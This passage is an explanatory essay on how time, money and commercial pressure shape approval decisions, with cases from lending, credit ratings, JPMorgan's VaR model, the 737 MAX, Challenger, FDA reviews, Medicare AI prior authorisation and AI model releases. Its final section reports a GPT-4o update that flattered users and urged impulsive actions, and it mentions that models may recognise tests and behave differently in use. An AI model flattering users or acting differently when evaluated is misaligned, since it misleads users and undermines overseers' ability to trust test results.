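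The original study's main data covered only securitised loans, so the study couldn't show whether a loan above 620 was more likely to be sold. If lenders make 100 loans at 619 and 200 at 621, and sell 80% of each group, there are twice as many securitised loans at 621 (160 rather than 80), but each loan is equally likely to be sold. Bubb and Kaufman used data that included the loans lenders kept. They found jumps in lending and in defaults at both 620 and 660, but no jump in the share securitised. The lenders' cut-offs also persisted in 2008 and 2009, after private securitisation had shut down.

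Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, replied with data on securitised and bank-held loans. They found that securitisation did affect screening in the market for low-documentation subprime loans, through the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them. They argued that Bubb and Kaufman had obscured the effect by pooling two separate markets, one for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might buy and one for loans that only private firms would. Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets overlapped, since 18% of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also objected to studying low-documentation loans alone, because deciding how much documentation to require is part of screening.

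The cut-offs persisted after private securitisation had stopped, which is hard to explain if easier sales were their only cause. The jump at 620 is therefore fairly weak evidence that securitisation made lenders careless. It is better evidence that lenders looked less closely at applicants who cleared a cut-off, which both sides found. It also suggests that the closer human checks below 620 caught something the score missed, though lenders may also have rejected many good borrowers.

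### When lenders stop using what the model can't see

A default model fitted to old loans depends partly on how lenders chose those loans. Suppose that, among applicants with the same score, those with secure jobs default 3% of the time and those with insecure jobs 15%. The data don't record job security. While loan officers check for it, 90% of the approved borrowers have secure jobs, and 4.2% of all approved borrowers default. A model trained on these loans correctly predicts 4.2%. If the officers then stop checking and half the approved borrowers have insecure jobs, the default rate rises to 9%. The model still predicts 4.2%, because its inputs haven't changed.

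Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) studied securitised subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006 in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*. As securitisation grew, lenders increasingly set interest rates using only the facts they reported to investors. A model fitted to loans from when securitisation was low predicted too few defaults among later loans. The errors were worst for borrowers about whom soft (hard-to-quantify) information would have been most useful. Falling house prices must explain some of the extra defaults, but they less obviously explain why the errors were worst for these borrowers.

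This is a form of Goodhart's law that can occur even if no borrower cheats. It also makes it harder to compare formulas with people. A bank might find that its model predicts well, dismiss its loan officers as unnecessary, and only then discover that the model's accuracy depended on their checks.

Loan officers can also get around a score by changing its inputs. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied a bank that based its consumer lending decisions entirely on hard information and rewarded officers for the volume of loans they made. When an application failed, an officer could change an entry and run the score again. Suppose an applicant's monthly expenses are about €1,000, and the system approves the loan if they are €950 or less. An officer who enters €1,000 and gets a refusal may then decide that €940 is an equally fair estimate,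 enter that instead, and get the loan approved.

Loan officers re-entered data more often for applications that first scored just short of the cut-off, and when the bank moved the cut-off, they did the same around the new one. Loans that took more attempts to pass were more likely to default, which suggests that many of the changes were not honest corrections, though some presumably were. The bank had removed officers' discretion over the decision, but they could still use discretion when entering the data, where it was harder to see. A bank can detect this by logging every attempt and comparing the first entry with the last.

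### Credit ratings and defaults that happen together

Investors in mortgage securities couldn't examine thousands of loans, so most relied on ratings from agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's. The top rating, AAA, worked much like an approval rule, because many funds could buy only highly rated securities. Regulators relied on ratings too. From 2002, US banks generally needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans they held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA-rated mortgage securities. The banks that created the securities paid the agencies' fees and could take their business to a more generous agency.

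A pool of risky loans can produce AAA securities because investors don't share the losses equally. The bank divides the repayments into slices, called tranches. The bottom tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only after the others are gone. The top tranche's safety depends on how likely many borrowers are to default at once.

Suppose a pool contains 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and its top tranche loses money only if more than 20 of them default. If defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about one in 50 million. But if the housing market has a 10% chance of crashing, each loan might have a 23% chance of default in a crash and a 3% chance otherwise. The average is still 5%, but the chance of more than 20 defaults is now about 7%. An analyst who estimated every borrower's average risk correctly but assumed that defaults were independent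 would understate the top tranche's chance of loss by a factor of more than a million.

Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) made the problem worse. To create one, a bank bought risky lower tranches from many pools, combined them and divided them into tranches again. Suppose each of these lower tranches loses money if more than 10 of the 100 loans in its pool default. In the example, this almost never happens in normal times and almost always happens in a crash, so each tranche has about a 10% chance of failing. Combining the tranches removes almost none of the risk, because nearly all of them fail in the same crash. If their failures were independent, it would be extremely rare for more than 30 out of 100 to fail.

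The agencies allowed for some correlation between defaults, but they had little data to estimate it. The US government's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) quotes a former Moody's manager as saying of the correlations for mortgage securities in CDOs that the company "made them up". About 80% of a typical CDO of this kind still got an AAA rating. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Standard & Poor's had estimated a 0.12% chance that an AAA-rated CDO would default within five years, but about 28% of these CDOs did.

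Ordinary mortgage securities lost less than their reputation suggests. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. However, *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) found that AAA-rated securities backed directly by home loans, without a government guarantee, had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. The largest rating errors were in CDOs, whose ratings depended most heavily on the correlation estimates. Many investors and regulators relied on the same few agencies, so they made the same errors at the same time.

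### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

Banks also use models to limit what their own traders can do. Value-at-risk (VaR) estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a given period, at a given confidence level. JPMorgan's main figure used a one-day period and a 95% confidence level, so a VaR of $100 million meant that the bank expected to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in 20, but it didn't indicate how much more.

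In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office was building a very large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The position pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk (VaR) limit of $125 million for several days. A US Senate subcommittee found that senior managers had temporarily raised the limit to $140 million while the office sought approval for a new VaR model, which staff expected to end the breach (*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, 2013). When the new model took effect in late January, the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The traders used the extra room under the limit to increase the position, which lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

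JPMorgan's own task force, which also reported in 2013, described how the model was approved. Its developer had never built a VaR model before. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied figures from one to another by hand. The bank's model reviewers noticed this but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process, which it never did. They also asked for only limited testing against past results.

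One of the spreadsheets was supposed to measure how much a rate had moved by dividing the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the right answer is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%. This error made the market look about half as volatile as it was, which lowered the VaR. It may not explain the whole drop, because the developer also meant the new model to be less conservative than the old one. In May the bank went back to the old model and raised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

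The old model wouldn't have predicted a $6.2 billion loss either, since a one-day measure is a poor guide to losses on a position that takes months to sell. But it did show that the bank was over its limit. The office may have sincerely believed that the old model overstated the risk, and that is sometimes a good reason to replace a model. But the people proposing the new model needed a lower number. A quantitative limit offers little protection if the people it restrains can get the calculation changed.

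### Letting lenders adjust the score

A large experiment found that discretion can also help. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with a company that provides credit scores and recommended credit limits to suppliers who let business customers pay later. The study covered 428 of these lenders and nearly 500,000 borrowers. A random half of the lenders got an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended limit, and were told to use it if they had private information about the customer.

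Lenders with the slider moved further from the recommendations. They made small cuts to many customers' credit and large increases to a few, without lending more overall. Over the next two months, the share of their lending that customers failed to pay on time fell by 13% relative to the control group. Fewer of their loans also went to debt collectors.

The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little data. For public companies, and for private ones with social media accounts, lenders with the slider did no better than those without it. Similarly, at the small-business lender Chen and colleagues studied, loan officers added more to the model's recommendations when they used more soft information, and less when they had conflicts of interest.

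Where several lenders competed for a customer, discretion led to more late payments. Lenders with the slider may have deliberately accepted more risk to win business, since their sales orders had a 68% larger increase than the control group's. The model predicted only whether a customer would pay on time.

Lenders in both groups could already depart from the recommendations to some extent, so the experiment doesn't compare people with a binding rule. Before the slider was introduced, their lending differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average. The slider made departures easier and, just as importantly, showed lenders the purpose of departing. The results cover only two months, and most of the "defaults" were payments up to 30 days late. One of the researchers sat on the scoring company's advisory board.

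The car-loan experiment reached the opposite conclusion about human judgement, probably in large part because a car lender's underwriter usually reviews a stranger's file, while a supplier may deal with a customer every week. However, no study has tested both kinds of lending in the same way.

### Model-risk guidance and inattentive reviewers

US bank regulators issued their main guidance on model risk in 2011, the year before JPMorgan's losses. They asked banks to have independent, well-informed people challenge each model and to compare its predictions with what happened. The regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. According to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance still covers testing, validation, monitoring, governance and models bought from outside vendors, but it sets out principles that banks can adapt to their own risks. It sets no enforceable standards,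 and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, as FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) also notes. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that its guidance didn't require small community banks to validate their models every year. The 2026 bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring. Statistical credit scores still count as models, but simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them don't. Generative AI and AI agents are outside the guidance altogether, because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. They planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including these systems. (The EU has gone in a different direction. Its highest court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself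 count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.)

Banks are using AI for work that loan staff used to do. Hartford Business Journal's *Liberty Bank makes a big play for AI adoption* describes how bankers at the Connecticut bank spent up to six hours preparing a small commercial property loan for review. AI now does most of that work in about 15 minutes, and bankers still make the final decision. But a banker who spent six hours on the figures may have noticed things that someone reading only the finished package will miss.

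Some bankers worry about automation bias. In Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), an April survey of 230 US banking professionals, 34% chose it as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, ahead of misaligned incentives (27%), a lack of skills (21%) and unauthorised use of AI (17%). Automation bias and misaligned incentives can reinforce each other, since a bank that rewards reviewers for speed gives them a reason to accept whatever the system recommends. Crosman's *Another potential AI problem* (2026) also reports growing concern among bank leaders about inattentive staff who miss the mistakes of models that are usually right.

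The survey measures opinion, not how often reviewers miss errors, and Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products to banks. There is some evidence that banks can improve decisions by encouraging staff to be more sceptical. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically.

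## How deadlines, workload and commercial pressure change approvals

Deployment pressure is any incentive of time, money, workload or competition that pushes an institution to approve, or to decide faster. For example, an airline may be waiting for its aircraft, or an AI company may have announced a release date. Pressure can lower the risk estimate by changing its inputs or the model that produces it, as at JPMorgan. It can raise the cut-off for acceptable risk. It can reduce the time reviewers spend on checks, as seems to have happened at mortgage lenders for applicants with credit scores above 620. It can also change who has to prove their case when the evidence is unclear.

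### Inputs: pilot response in the 737 MAX assessment

In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false sensor reading set off a flight-control program called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Each aircraft had two sensors for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two categories below "catastrophic" on the FAA's severity scale. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that this classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by making the nose pitch down, but it hadn't simulated a failed sensor, which also sets off several other warnings. The accident crews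 got all of these at once and didn't respond as Boeing had assumed.

A small change in the assumption that crews will correct the failure makes a large difference to the crash risk. If the failure happens once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for a "major" failure, and one crew in 100 doesn't correct it, there is a crash every 10 million hours. That is 100 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. A catastrophic rating would also have ruled out relying on a single sensor.

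A US House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had evidence against its assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. Official guidance assumed four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. The committee said that Boeing withheld this from the FAA. Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail at low speed, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but kept the "major" rating. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that key FAA certification engineers were unaware of the change.

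Boeing had commercial reasons to avoid a worse rating. It was competing with a new Airbus model, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX. But FAA guidance allowed Boeing's assumption about pilots, and other manufacturers used it too. The inquiries can't show that Boeing's engineers would have chosen differently without the pressure, though they do show that Boeing kept a false assumption that would have been expensive to correct.

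### Choosing a model and moving the cut-off

If an institution has several defensible models, it can get a lower risk estimate by choosing among them. Suppose a project's true risk is 6% and the cut-off is 5%. Three models are right on average, but their estimates vary around the true value with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A model chosen in advance has about a 31% chance of estimating the risk below 5%. If the errors are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the three will. A manager who runs all three and reports the lowest estimate will usually get approval for a project that should be rejected.

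Institutions can also relax the cut-off, usually through exceptions. In July 1985, engineers found that a rubber seal, or O-ring, in one of the Space Shuttle's booster rockets had failed on an earlier flight. According to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA then placed a formal constraint on later launches. The booster project's manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. The senior officials responsible for that launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

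A cut-off can also drift without any waivers. Suppose engineers accept damage up to 10% worse than the worst they have already accepted. After ten such small steps, they could be accepting 2.6 times the original damage.

### Less time for each case

Suppose an insurer receives 2,000 requests a day and has ten reviewers who each work eight hours. Together they have 4,800 minutes, or 2.4 minutes per request. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, they can check at most 400 requests and must decide the other 1,600 without reviewing them.

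In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how time pressure affects experts who have AI advice. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. In each round, the experts had only ten seconds per image for half of the images. The AI was a real system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

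The researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for a common DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI followed it to the wrong side. Nineteen of these errors happened with the time limit and 19 without it, but those made under the limit were larger, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. The experts also gave the AI's estimates more weight when they were rushed.

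With only 19 cases in each group, the difference in severity could be due to chance. Some of the 7% may also be noise, because experts who look at the same image twice sometimes change their minds even without advice. And a ten-second countdown doesn't closely reproduce the pressure of a long queue of cases at the end of a shift.

The AI reduced the experts' average error from 15.3 to 12.2 points with the time limit and from 13.6 to 11.7 without it. But when experts followed the AI in moving their estimates across the 25% line, they were wrong in 38 of 67 cases. An institution that measures only average error could miss this, even though the yes-or-no decision depends on which side of the line the estimate falls.

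### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has agreed to deadlines for its reviews. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. Reviewers who were running out of time may have approved drugs they would otherwise have questioned further.

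Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the FDA disputed the study's data and couldn't reproduce its numbers. The agency's drug chief, Janet Woodcock, said, "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready", according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Carpenter admitted in July that the study had missed four or five serious warnings, but said that the agency had missed many as well. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected figures show that 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later got a "boxed" warning, the strongest type, or left the market, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

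The FDA's own table covers the same number of drugs:

| | Approved near deadline (88) | All others (226) |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5 (5.7%) | 6 (2.7%) |
| New boxed warning | 10 (11.4%) | 19 (8.4%) |

Neither difference is statistically significant, which was the agency's main reply. But with so few withdrawals, the data can't rule out a large effect. They are compatible with a withdrawal rate for the deadline drugs anywhere from slightly lower than for the other drugs to about eight percentage points higher.

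The two sides are closer than they sounded. The FDA also listed the drugs by name. If we combine its two lists and count each drug once, 13 of the 88 deadline drugs (15%) had a serious problem, which is exactly Carpenter's revised figure. Among the other drugs, 23 of 226 (10%) did, which is twice Carpenter's figure. The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about how many of the other drugs had serious problems.

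The comparison has another weakness. By the FDA's definition, every deadline drug won approval in its first round of review, while many of the others went through two or three rounds. A difference in safety could come from those extra rounds and not from haste in the final weeks. (Of course, a deadline might be the reason that a reviewer approves a drug instead of asking for another round.)

Later research looked at deadlines that no law or agreement had set. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. December accounts for about 15% of US approvals, nearly twice the average for other months, according to the American Economic Association's summary. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening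 incidents and deaths, especially the drugs that regulators had rushed most. There is less reason to expect riskier drugs to come up for approval just before a holiday, so this is better evidence that haste itself does harm, though companies' own schedules might explain some of the pattern.

The FDA has since promised even faster reviews to holders of a new priority voucher, with decisions in one to two months. It announced the first nine recipients in October 2025. Congressman Jake Auchincloss complained in a letter to the agency that it had not explained how it chose them.

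### Insurers' refusals and the Medicare pilot

Commercial pressure favours false refusals when an insurer saves money by refusing claims. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The company's software picked out claims that didn't match its list of accepted diagnoses, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the system was used mostly for cheap, routine tests that patients had already received, so it did not deny anyone care.

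Government investigators have found wrongful refusals at other insurers. The federal health department's inspector general examined a sample of refusals from June 2019 by large private insurers in Medicare, the US public programme mainly for people over 65. Of the refused requests for treatment, 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2024, a Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare had refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of the process. The increase doesn't show how many of the refusals were wrong.

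In early 2025, federal judges allowed parts of lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth to proceed, without deciding whether the patients' claims were true. The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed. Even if that is true, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be lower, because very few patients appeal and those with strong cases are probably the most likely to do so.

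Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required approval before treatment. A pilot called WISeR changed this in six states on 1 January 2026. Private companies, which may use AI, now review requests for selected procedures that officials consider prone to waste or fraud. A human clinician must review every refusal. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves when requests don't lead to a paid claim. They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and earn less if they score badly on quality.

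These safeguards may not be enough. Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal and nothing for an approval. If one in ten wrongly refused patients appeals and wins, a wrong refusal still earns the company $90 on average. The quality scores and the clinicians then have to provide almost all of the company's incentive to get the decision right.

*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes government records from the pilot, which include reports of harm to patients. On 6 February, officials told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for up to 23 days, although the limit was three. They also questioned another company's "denial patterns" and threatened to withhold a third company's pay. The companies that replied mostly blamed the rushed start. In April, Washington state hospitals reported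 that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to receive in about two.

In its first six months, the pilot reduced spinal steroid injections by about 15% and use of the other targeted services by about 20% compared with other states, according to a study summarised in Levin-Scherz (2026), *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. Use of other services didn't change significantly. The drop could mean less waste, which was the aim, but the figures don't distinguish patients who avoided a useless injection from those who gave up on a useful one or were still waiting, so they can't show how many refusals were false.

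WISeR was still running in late 2026 and is due to last until the end of 2031. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but the bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that kept the pilot going expires on 11 December.

### The burden of proof: Challenger

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Shuttle's boosters, heard that the next morning's launch would take place in freezing weather. They feared that cold O-rings would be too stiff to seal the booster joints in time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and in a teleconference that evening the company recommended not launching below that temperature.

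NASA's managers challenged the recommendation. Somebody pointed out that hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. When asked to put a number on the concern, Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, answered, "I couldn't quantify it." George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it.

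Thiokol's team went off the line to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, one of the managers, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers. They told NASA that the evidence about temperature was inconclusive and recommended launching.

Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, it had to show that it was not ready, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". Nobody could have proved that, because seals had leaked before without destroying a Shuttle.

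Switching the burden of proof can reverse a decision without changing the estimate or the cut-off, and it matters more when the risk is more uncertain. Suppose engineers can say only that the risk is between 1% and 20%, and the cut-off is 5%. If the people who want to launch must show that the risk is below 5%, they can't, and the launch stops. If the people who object must show that it is above 5%, they can't either, and the launch goes ahead.

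The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at NASA's urging, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to his thinking. The most senior officials in charge of the launch didn't hear about the objections.

### Vaughan's rival account

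The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger launch expecting to find misconduct. After going through NASA's documents, she concluded that the Commission had misunderstood them. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* explains that the managers had followed NASA's rules, including those on what to report to their superiors. Vaughan calls the launch a mistake and traces it to decisions made over nearly ten years.

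Engineers expected some damage on a new, reusable vehicle. Each time they found a damaged seal, they treated it as a new risk, analysed it, found a local cause and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The next flights often came back undamaged. In this way, engineers and managers came to see damage as normal, even though the design had never allowed for it. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Schedule pressure contributed by discouraging them from stopping flights for long tests, without anyone having to decide that the schedule mattered more than safety.

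Vaughan also thinks NASA's respect for numbers did harm that night. Its engineers had learned to trust quantitative analysis over intuition. That is a sensible standard for judging claims that a launch is safe, but they applied it to a warning too. Thiokol's engineers had also rushed to finish before midnight, when costly launch preparations would begin, and their charts contained errors that weakened their case.

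They had the numbers they needed. All four earlier flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had shown heat damage or leaks, compared with three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. Nobody made that comparison until after the accident. It would have answered the objection that temperature didn't matter, though it wouldn't have given the probability of losing the Shuttle.

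The two accounts disagree about blame more than about what happened. Vaughan's better explains why experienced people on both sides accepted seals that kept getting damaged, and why, by her account, only one of Thiokol's engineers expected a catastrophe. But even if everyone followed the rules, Lund's testimony is strong evidence that the burden of proof shifted that night. The same shift happened in 2003, when engineers worried about damage to the Shuttle Columbia found that they had to prove the damage was dangerous. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes that the official report on the Columbia accident echoed the findings on Challenger.

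### Fixed rules and judgement under pressure

A fixed rule is hard to argue with on the day of the decision. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that NASA wouldn't have launched Challenger if he had known of a 53°F limit. If that limit had been in the official launch criteria, the engineers wouldn't have had to win a late-night argument against launching.

People can weaken a safety limit long before a decision depends on it. The FAA's limits on catastrophic failures didn't change while Boeing certified the 737 MAX, but they didn't apply to the MCAS flight-control software because Boeing had rated its failure as less serious. That rating affected every 737 MAX Boeing delivered. People can also set a limit aside when it does apply, as NASA did with its waivers, and some of NASA's launch criteria were only advisory. On the night of the Challenger teleconference, the weather in the booster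 recovery area was outside its advisory limit, and the launch still went ahead.

People who rely on judgement can back down at the last moment, as they did at Thiokol, but they can also refuse for a reason that no rule contains. Thiokol's engineers nearly stopped the launch without a number or a rule to support them, and given Hardy's statement, a firm no from their managers would probably have stopped it. An official who checks whether a form is complete cannot refuse on such grounds unless the rule also lets people stop an approval.

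Changes to a rule are easier to trace than pressure in a meeting, which may leave no record. A new input, model or limit usually leaves one that an auditor can date and compare with the cases then awaiting approval. The details of the Challenger teleconference are public only because seven people died and a commission questioned the participants under oath. A fixed rule seems to be the better protection when people with no stake in the approval control its inputs, model and cut-off. It matters more that someone independent can still refuse approval if the people seeking it control them, as JPMorgan's traders' own office largely did.

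## Decisions to release AI models

An AI company deciding whether to release a model has usually built the model, designed most of the tests and set the limits itself, and it earns money if it releases the model. It also has no record of past catastrophes to check its estimates against.

### What a developer knows before launch

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described the evidence it uses to decide whether to release a model in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It runs each new model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding. Experienced staff also talk to the model and form an impression of it, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Safety tests check how the model responds to dangerous requests and sensitive subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also tests whether its most capable models could help with cyberattacks or biological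 weapons, and asks people inside and outside the company to try to break their safeguards. Finally, it runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users.

None of this yields a probability of serious harm, so somebody has to argue from the test results to a conclusion about risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes long arguments of this kind. Its *Risk Report* of August 2026 uses eight numbered claims to argue that the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, is low. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic offers four lines of evidence for this claim, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. On its own, each line of evidence makes such misalignment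 only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Whether four such findings justify "very unlikely" depends on whether they are independent. If each one alone would reduce a 50% chance of hidden misalignment to 20%, four independent findings would together reduce it to about 0.4%. But if all four rest on one assumption, for example that models behave the same way in tests as in use, the chance stays close to 20%. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

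### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, sets one at the point where AI can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A risk threshold limits expected harm, for example to no more than one additional attack every 50 years.

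Suppose 20 groups a year try to make such a weapon, and a model would raise each group's chance of success by one percentage point. The model would then add an expected 0.2 attacks a year, or one every five years. If the developer's safeguards deny 95% of the groups any useful help, this falls to 0.01 a year, or one per century. The model is equally capable in both cases, but it meets the risk threshold only with the safeguards.

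But nobody knows how many groups would attempt an attack or how much the model would help them. If each of those two figures could be three times too high or too low, the estimate with safeguards ranges from one attack in about 900 years to one in 11 years.

Capability thresholds can also contain numbers and still be hard to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. In the company's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain from larger computers and better methods, so a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain. Staff still have to judge whether to expect such a year and what would cause it.

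### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training.

OpenAI's offline tests of the new version generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no pre-launch test for it. The company gave the measurements more weight than the testers' unease and launched the new version.

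The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its account of 2 May, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to stop a launch, and to let qualitative signals block one even when the metrics look good.

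The episode shows how several good results can all miss the same problem. The A/B test partly measured user approval, which the new training signal also rewarded, so a model could do well on the test by flattering users. This is another example of Goodhart's law. Adding more users to the same test would have made the result more precise without exposing the problem.

The case is much weaker evidence that companies should trust their testers' impressions. It became well known because the launch failed, and OpenAI hasn't published how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Suppose 5 of 100 updates are harmful, and testers have doubts about 4 of those and 19 of the others. Holding every doubtful update would prevent 4 bad launches and delay 19 harmless ones. That is worthwhile if a bad launch does more than about five times as much harm as a delay, which seems likely if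 the delay means a few days of further tests.

OpenAI could also withdraw the update within days, whereas a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, can't take them back. OpenAI didn't specify how strong a tester's doubts have to be or who decides, and its promise means little if the people who want the launch can dismiss those doubts.

### Anthropic's change from preset thresholds to argued reports

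Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, required the company to apply stricter safeguards if a model passed a capability threshold. This was close to an approval rule in which approval depended on the safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a level of safeguards called ASL-3 for some models, which includes filters against weapons-related requests and stronger protection against theft of the model weights.

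Such a rule works only if somebody can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research. But it added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it rewrote the policy two weeks later.

Anthropic (2026), explaining version 3.0, described a "zone of ambiguity" around the old thresholds. Its models now passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily. When models failed those tests, the company had a good argument that the risk was low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high, because answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. Anthropic supported a large trial of practical laboratory work, but its results were also ambiguous, and stronger models had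 appeared by the time such studies finished.

When the evidence is this uncertain, the decision depends on which side has to prove its case, as it did on the night before the Challenger launch. Anthropic required evidence that the model was safe, and applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. But it found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for persuading other companies or governments to do the same.

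Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as public targets, not hard commitments. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. These call for a developer to make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if other developers don't.

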